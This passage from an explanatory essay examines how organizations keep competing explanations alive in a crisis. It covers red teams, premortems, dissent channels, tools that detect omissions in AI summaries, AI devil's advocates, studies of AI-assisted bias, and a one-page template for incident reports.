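There is better evidence that premortems reduce overconfidence. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 people evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than other methods, such as listing its advantages and disadvantages. It is unknown whether the lower confidence was more accurate. If the plan was good, the premortem made people doubt it for no reason, and in a crisis that doubt could delay a sound decision.

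### Teams whose job is to disagree

All these methods depend on a manager who wants to hear objections. Heuer seems to have recognized this, since his book's closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, gives analysts a checklist and managers steps for creating an environment where good analysis can flourish. Some organizations also set up a red team, a group that independently challenges their plans or conclusions.

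The CIA's Red Cell is one of the best-known attempts to keep competing explanations alive. George Tenet, then the agency's director, created it just after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to produce ideas that ordinary analysis would not. Its memos are labeled as deliberately unconventional and meant to provoke thought. One memo, leaked in 2010, was about what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism.

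Such a memo can widen the range of possibilities a policymaker considers, but it doesn't establish whether this morning's report about a ship's cargo is correct. The notice frees the authors to be wrong, but it also permits readers to treat the memo as an interesting diversion.

A red team can also test one specific conclusion. In 2011, shortly before US forces raided the compound in Pakistan where they believed Osama bin Laden was living, analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center led a fresh review of the evidence and looked for other explanations. They were less confident than the CIA's team, but they found no explanation that was more likely. The review did not change the decision to raid the compound, where bin Laden was found, but it gave the president a better idea of how uncertain the intelligence was.

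The British Ministry of Defence has published a handbook for this kind of work, the *Red Teaming Guide* (2013). It advises commanders to plan for a red team from the outset, give it clear objectives, support it, and create conditions in which people accept criticism. It also warns that badly conducted red teaming is pointless. Together with the two American cases, it suggests four conditions for a team that challenges explanations in a crisis:

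- **Independence.** The people who wrote the original assessment shouldn't choose the team or decide its members' promotions. Complete outsiders have a different problem, because they may not know enough about payment systems or shipping to notice what is odd.
- **Access to the raw material.** The team needs the original logs, messages or intercepts. Security rules often get in the way of this in intelligence work, and in a company the legal department may.
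- **Timing.** The team has to report while the decision is still open, and before leaders have committed themselves to an explanation in public.
- **An answer.** Somebody in charge must reply to the team's main objections and give reasons.

The last condition, a duty to reply to objections, is the easiest to leave out. The US State Department has a similar rule. Diplomats who object to a policy through its Dissent Channel are promised a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. An incident team would need one within the hour, but two sentences might be enough: "We think the logins are unrelated because they came from a contractor who was traveling. Security is calling the contractor now." A duty to reply doesn't force anyone to change course, but it makes an objection harder to ignore, and the leader may discover that there is no good answer to it.

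### How challenge becomes ritual

Requiring people to challenge an explanation does not ensure that they take the challenge seriously. After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's weapons, a 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use alternative analysis. In a later survey of 80 analysts at one agency, about a third reported never using structured techniques. Time pressure did not explain which analysts used them, but analysts who had received training and thought the techniques valuable were more likely to do so.

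People may use these methods only on paper. A team that has already settled on an explanation can fill in a matrix afterward and adjust the ratings to favor it, which is easy because analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) has no exact definition of "consistent." A manager can appoint the same devil's advocate every week until colleagues stop listening. Red teams can also become a formality. Members who want to be invited back learn to raise clever objections that are easy to fix, and leaders learn to mention in briefings that a red team reviewed the plan.

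An organization could look for this by recording whether each challenge led anyone to revise a probability, ask for more evidence or change a decision. If forty challenges in a year led to none of these, either the original explanations were remarkably good or the exercise was a formality. Checking a few of those explanations against what investigators later found would help show which. Counting only reversed decisions would be a mistake, because it would reward objections for their own sake and would have counted the bin Laden review as a failure.

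### What the challengers read

AI summaries make access to the raw material more important. Suppose the payment company gives its red team the same one-page summary the managers have read, and the summary leaves out the engineer's report about the servers. Even if the red team is independent, consulted early and entitled to an answer, it can't bring up a report it has never seen. It can point out that strange logins are common and that nobody has confirmed an attack, but it will probably end up arguing only about how to interpret the logins.

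The managers may then be worse off than if they had no red team, because they will reasonably trust their explanation more after it survives a challenge that could not have exposed the mistake. Likewise, a red team would have needed the Chinese ship's cargo manifest, not just the finished intelligence report, to find the chatbot's mistake.

Reading every message would defeat the purpose of a summary, so the red team has to choose which ones to read. Suppose the incident channel contains 200 messages, one of which is the engineer's report, and the team has time to read 20. If it picks them at random, it has a 10 percent chance of finding the report. If the summary cites the 150 messages it used, and the report is not among them, the team can pick its 20 from the other 50, which raises the chance to 40 percent.

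Most of those 50 messages will be trivial, and this approach can't catch a message that the summary cited but distorted. To find lost hedges and misread documents, somebody also has to compare the summary's main claims with their sources. One person could do this while another reads what the summary left out. Both should read some of the raw messages before the summary's conclusion, because trials so far have not shown that ACH weakens first impressions.

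## Summaries and tools that keep disagreement visible

A red team can catch what a summary leaves out, but few organizations can assign one to every summary. Developers are trying to build similar checks into software. Researchers have tested these tools on film reviews, meeting transcripts and medical notes, and with volunteers who made decisions online. Nobody has tested them in an organization during a live crisis, so the evidence is indirect.

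### Combining the sources before writing

A model that summarizes conflicting sources usually decides which account to favor while it writes. In January 2026, Aghaebe and colleagues proposed making that decision first, in a separate step that people can inspect. They tested the idea on film reviews:

1. A language model reads each review and records whether the critic liked or disliked up to seven aspects of the film, such as its plot and pacing.
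2. A fixed rule combines these records into one description of the film.
3. A second model turns each part of the description into a sentence and joins the sentences into a paragraph. It works only from the combined description.

The rule looks for the description $\omega$ that disagrees as little as possible with all the reviews taken together:

$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega} f\bigl(d(\omega, K_1), \dots, d(\omega, K_n)\bigr)$$

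Here $K_i$ is the record of review $i$, $d$ measures how far a description is from that record, and $f$ combines the distances into one number. If several descriptions tie, the software averages them.

The choice of $f$ can change the result. In the invented outbreak, suppose the clinic, the newspaper, the radio station and the mayor's office all blame the festival's food, and the school nurse's report counts against it. If $f$ adds up the distances, "food" disagrees with one source and "not food" disagrees with four, so the result is "food", as it would be in a majority vote. If $f$ takes the largest single distance instead, the two answers tie because each fully contradicts at least one source, and their average is "disputed". Adding up the distances also gives a tie if the health office first removes the three copies of the clinic's report. An explicit rule can therefore smooth opinions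 as thoroughly as a model does, but people can see this happening and change the rule.

Aghaebe and colleagues compared their method with two others. In one, the model had to fuse all the reviews as it wrote, and in the other it answered questions about the reviews before summarizing them. The table shows GPT-4.1's ratings, from 1 to 10, of how well the summaries preserved contrasts between critics.

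| Model that wrote the summary | Fused reviews while writing | Answered questions first | Combined opinions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 1.2 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 3.3 | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 6.7 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 (14B) | 6.4 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 6.7 | no result | 5.1 |

The method improved the two Llama models' poor results, made little difference to the Qwen models compared with fusing, and made GPT-5's results worse. Some of that improvement probably came from the first step, in which a much larger model with 72 billion parameters processed the reviews for the Llama models.

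An organization that uses a leading model therefore has little reason to expect better summaries from this method. It might still want the records from the first step, which show who holds which view. But the aspects that critics disagree about are known in advance, while the correct explanation of a crisis may be one that nobody has listed.

### Looking for what is missing

Software that checks summaries usually tests whether the source supports each statement. This misses omissions, because an omission leaves no statement to check. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (November 2026) describes a method that changes the source instead.

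In the payment outage, an engineer reported that only the servers with the new update had failed. To find out whether a summary includes this fact, the software replaces "new update" in the source with, say, "old software" and leaves the summary alone. A language model then calculates how probable the summary's words are given each version of the source. If $X$ is the original source, $X'$ the altered one, $S$ the summary and $\ell$ the average log-probability of its tokens, the software calculates

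$$\Delta = \ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X').$$

If a summary includes the engineer's fact, it fits the altered source badly, so $\Delta$ is large. A $\Delta$ near zero suggests that the summary left the fact out.

The researchers tried this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair contained a chosen fact and the other did not. They measured how often the method rated a summary that omitted the fact as more suspicious than one that included it. The method scored 76 to 83 percent, depending on the model, compared with 64 percent for the best of the other methods and 50 percent for guessing. But the probabilities also shifted when the researchers reworded the source without changing its meaning. After they corrected for this, a version of the method that made only one replacement per fact scored 59 to 62 percent.

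Somebody also has to choose which fact to look for. A manager who already suspects that the engineer's report matters can look for it in the summary without software. The method would be more useful for checking hundreds of summaries a day for facts that an organization always wants to see, such as alarms or missing staff.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks AI summaries of medical documents against their sources. After one model writes the summary, a second rates how important each source sentence is and how well the summary covers it. The tool highlights sentences that seem both important and missing, and a clinician decides whether to add them. It also flags statements in the summary that the source doesn't support.

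### What CARE guarantees

CARE highlights a sentence if its scores for importance and omission each pass a threshold. Bedi and colleagues set the two thresholds using documents in which GPT-5 had marked the important omissions. The thresholds guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that CARE misses at most 15 percent of important omissions, averaged over documents.

CARE could have that average and still do very poorly on some documents. If it found every important omission in 80 incidents and missed three-quarters of them in another 20, it would still miss 15 percent on average. Those 20 could all be unusual incidents, where an omission does the most harm. In the tests on long documents, CARE left at least one important omission unhighlighted in 56 to 94 percent of cases.

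The guarantee requires at least 19 documents with marked omissions. If the true average were 15 percent or more, the chance of a perfect result on any one document would be at most 85 percent, and the chance of $n$ perfect results in a row would be at most $0.85^n$. That limit first falls below 5 percent at $n = 19$. Many organizations have records of at least 19 past incidents.

The guarantee also assumes that new documents resemble the old ones, which is a serious problem in a crisis. Suppose the payment company sets its thresholds using 30 past outages, nearly all of them caused by failed updates. If an intruder then breaks in, messages about logins may matter far more than before, and the 15 percent limit no longer applies. Bedi and colleagues found that thresholds worked less reliably on documents of a different type or length unless they were reset. The company couldn't reset its thresholds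 during the attack, because somebody would first have to know which messages were important.

Even experts may disagree about what counts as an omission. When two clinicians marked the omissions in 15 summaries of doctor-patient conversations, CARE missed an average of 7 percent of one clinician's omissions and 21 percent of the other's.

The tool also creates extra reading. It highlighted 26 to 29 percent of the sentences in short radiology reports and medical conversations, but 62 to 72 percent in longer documents. At the higher rate, it would highlight at least 124 messages in an incident channel of 200, so it might save the team little reading.

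In a small trial, three clinicians completed 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE. Without it, they found 50 percent of the important omissions. With it, either the clinician or the tool found 79 percent, but that figure counts every omission CARE highlighted, even if the clinician ignored it. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose only to 60 percent, and that increase could be due to chance. Reviews took no longer with CARE. In an automated check, editing reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without CARE, so the trial doesn't show that CARE improved the final summaries.

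### Widening the list of explanations

A tool that recovers every sentence of the source can't supply an explanation that nobody has written down. Zhong and colleagues tested whether AI models can produce such explanations. They built 988 cases from finished documents, including 146 public reports on IT failures and 103 safety investigations, by removing the conclusions and keeping the facts. Fifteen models then proposed explanations or predictions and ways to test them. Another model compared the answers in pairs on qualities such as breadth and how well the facts supported them.

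Answers from the three best models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, won about 71 percent of their comparisons. Hypotheses that the researchers extracted from the original documents won 58 percent. On safety investigations, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated higher than the original hypotheses. All these models predate the leading models of late 2026, so current models may do better.

The comparisons did not measure whether an answer included the true cause, and a broad, well-argued list can still omit it. The cases were also tidier than a live incident because investigators had already decided which facts were worth reporting. In a real outage, someone has to find those facts among hundreds of messages.

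Access to 12 structured techniques, including analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), raised the rating of the weakest model, Kimi-K2.5, by 88 points but lowered that of Claude Opus 4.6 by nearly 60. The best and worst models were about 360 points apart. Zhong and colleagues attribute some failures to "candidate compression", apparently meaning that models discarded possible explanations as they worked through the steps. A team that uses such techniques should save the model's first list of explanations before the model refines it.

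*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets a person and a model build a map of an argument together. The software extracts claims, evidence, assumptions and objections from a set of documents and links each one to its source. The model can suggest additions, but nothing enters the person's working map until that person accepts it. The software can also compare rival claims in a matrix like the one used in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), with the evidence that best distinguishes between them at the top.

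In one demonstration, an analyst uses five public reports to judge whether the United States can close its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. The matrix shows that most of the evidence fits both answers. For example, reliance on China confirms the shortage but hardly helps to predict how long it will last. The analyst therefore lists developments that would distinguish between the answers, such as new factories starting production. An ordinary summary of the same reports could easily have presented evidence of a shortage as evidence that it will continue.

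In another demonstration, the map shows 16 pieces of evidence that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients and 4 against, but 12 of the 16 come from studies of mice. The software lets the analyst color evidence by source, which makes this easy to see. A health office could use the same feature to notice that four messages all go back to one clinic.

Vink and colleagues wrote these demonstrations themselves. They also showed the software to four professionals, none of whom worked in intelligence or emergency response. One, a consultant, worried about handing over the sorting of documents, because doing it was "also my way of learning to understand those documents". The researchers did not measure whether the software improved anyone's decisions. It also works with a fixed set of documents, whereas a crisis keeps producing new ones.

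### AI as devil's advocate

An AI devil's advocate is only playing a role, as an appointed human critic is, but it has no career to protect and can be used in every meeting.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with GPT-3.5. Groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, with advice from a separate AI model that was right 66 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 argued against the majority in some groups and against the AI's advice in others. Arguing against the majority made no significant difference. When GPT-3.5 argued against the advice and replied to what people said, groups became better at telling good advice from bad. These groups made the best decisions but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so a team's opinion of such a tool is a poor guide to its value.

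The result suggests that an AI advocate should challenge the AI summary rather than the team. GPT-3.5 is now very old, but later experiments don't settle whether newer models make better advocates. The hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues can't show how much of the groups' improvement came from GPT-5's objections and how much from its summaries and its messages to quiet members. The experiment does offer a way to limit interruptions. After each new message, GPT-5 rated from 0 to 100 how helpful each kind of contribution would be, and it wrote to the group only if one scored above 70.

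Those groups were strangers of equal status, but a crisis team usually has a boss. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" and gave the junior reasons to prefer a different option. One version of the AI helped by raising its own objections, and the other also rewrote the junior's private messages and posted them as its own.

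| Juniors' average rating | No AI | AI's own objections | AI also relayed the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Felt marginalized | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.8 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

Having the AI relay the juniors' views was meant to protect them, but it made them feel less safe. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) attributes this to juniors watching seniors ignore their arguments. Seniors admitted that they ignored the messages because they came from an AI. When the AI raised its own objections, juniors felt less alone, but the outcome hardly changed. Across the experiment, groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80 percent of the time.

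The tasks had no correct answer, so the seniors were not necessarily wrong. But if the junior were the engineer who noticed which servers had failed, an AI might make the observation easier to dismiss by passing it on without the engineer's name. Anonymity may still be worth that risk for someone who fears retaliation.

### Help by default or on request

How a tool offers help also matters. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organization, with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. One group had no AI. A second could click to ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help. A third saw the AI by default and had to send it at least one message before answering. A fourth had to do the same, but its AI asked questions to encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

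The experiment tested four biases:

- Decoy effect. A magazine offers a cheap online subscription and an expensive one for print and online. Some people also saw a pointless third option, print alone for the same high price, which can make the expensive bundle look like a bargain.
- Sunk cost. People had booked a meeting room and then heard of a better one that was free. Some had already paid $300 for the first room and others only $30.
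- Outcome bias. A taxi driver takes the more reliable of two routes. Some people read that the passenger missed a flight anyway, and then chose a route for the next trip.
- Anchoring. People saw a random number, either 100 or 50,000, before they estimated how many babies are born in the United States each day.

The table shows the size of each bias. The first three rows give the difference in percentage points between people who saw the two versions of a question, and the last row gives the difference between their median estimates. Bold marks a statistically significant difference from the group without AI.

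| Bias | No AI | On request | By default | Prompts reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy effect | 10 | **18** | **30** | 17 |
| Sunk cost | 29 | 23 | **16** | 24 |
| Outcome bias | 32 | 26 | **10** | 25 |
| Anchoring | 24,000 | **10,000** | **2,000** | 20,000 |

By default, the AI reduced three of the biases and tripled the fourth. When BIT tried the decoy question, the AI sometimes recognized the decoy, explained how it works, and still recommended the option that the decoy makes attractive. A summary could likewise anchor its readers even if it warns them about anchoring.

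The improvement in anchoring is weak evidence about crises. When people had AI by default, their median estimates were close to the correct figure of about 9,900 births, whichever number they had seen first. The AI probably gave them the answer, which it can't do when nobody knows the cause of an outage. The sunk-cost result is more relevant, because a team that has spent an hour on one theory faces a similar temptation to continue.

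AI that encouraged reflection did not significantly reduce any of the four biases. Its one clear effect was on a moral dilemma, where people were more consistent in judging two ways of sacrificing one person to save five. General questions such as "what are we assuming?" may therefore help less than a specific argument, although that argument can be wrong.

These results are uncertain because many people dropped out. In the group without AI, 94 percent finished, compared with 83 percent of those who could ask for help, 70 percent of those with AI by default and 65 percent of those with the reflective AI. The people who stayed may have been more patient or more willing to follow advice. BIT calculated that under the worst assumptions about those who left, some of the effects could shrink or reverse. The benefits also disappeared once the AI was removed, and the groups did equally well on new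 decoy and sunk-cost questions.

### A one-page template

The template below is an untested proposal based on this evidence and on the studies of teams and summaries in earlier sections. The example uses the payment outage, with some invented details.

| Heading | What to include | Payment outage at 10:15 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | What people saw, when, and who reported it first. Who has not reported yet. | Payments have been failing since shortly after 9. Only servers with the new update have failed (engineer, 9:40). Overnight logins "may come from an intruder" (security desk, 8:50, repeated by customer support). No reply yet from the firewall contractor. |
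| Explanations | Every explanation that is still plausible, with a named person's rough estimate of its probability. | Faulty update 60%, cyberattack 25%, supplier failure 5%, something else 10% (incident manager). |
| Contrary evidence | The strongest fact against each explanation. | Update: it ran on a test server for a week without trouble. Attack: servers without the update still work. Supplier: it reports normal service. |
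| Dissent | Who disagrees, in their own words, and the manager's reply. | Security analyst: "An intruder could have altered the update." Reply: we will check the file. |
| Next test | A check whose result depends on which explanation is right, who will do it and by when. | Compare the installed update with the original, then remove it from one server. An altered file points to an attack. If the file is intact and only that server recovers, the update is probably faulty. Engineer, by 10:40. |

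Observations come first because early impressions are hard to undo and the Volvo engineers found timelines more dependable than proposed causes. A model can draft the observations from the incident channel. It should be instructed to attribute every claim and leave conflicts unresolved, as in the prompt that preserved both sides' accounts of a medieval battle. The page should link to the messages the model left out and label AI-written text, as the June 2026 essay in the CIA's journal recommended.

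People should write the dissent themselves and sign it if that is safe, because the senior members in Lee and colleagues' experiment found it easy to ignore an AI. If nobody disagrees, the team can ask a model for the best objection to the summary and label that objection as AI-written. Under the last heading, each new explanation has to come with a way to test it, which keeps the team from drifting.

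The template is much longer than "suspected cause: faulty update". If someone needs six minutes to check and complete it, and the team issues one every half hour, it takes up a fifth of that person's time. Small teams may not be able to spare that time, and large teams may fill in the template carelessly.

Listing the explanations together can also create false balance. The supplier appears alongside the update, although the manager thinks the update is 12 times as likely to be at fault. The probabilities are meant to correct this impression, but readers may anchor on them. Once a test has ruled out an explanation, the team should remove it and record the result so that nobody repeats the test.

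Readers who see the same objections every half hour will eventually skip them. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) proposes that a moderate amount of challenge from an AI helps a group, while too much overloads people and makes their decisions worse. The paper did not measure this effect, but the hypothesis fits the common experience of ignoring an alarm that goes off too often. Highlighting only what has changed since the last edition would help regular readers, while newcomers could still read the whole page.

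Finally, the template can delay action if people think they must complete it first. Suppose the manager is 60 percent sure that the update is at fault, and filling in the page would reveal a mistake but take six minutes. If removing the update by mistake would waste ten minutes, the expected loss from acting at once is $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ minutes. That is less than the six minutes needed for the page, so the team should remove the update and write the page afterward. If the manager is just as sure that there has been an attack, and disconnecting the service by mistake would waste four hours, the expected loss is $0.4 \times 240 = 96$ minutes, so the team should fill in the page first.
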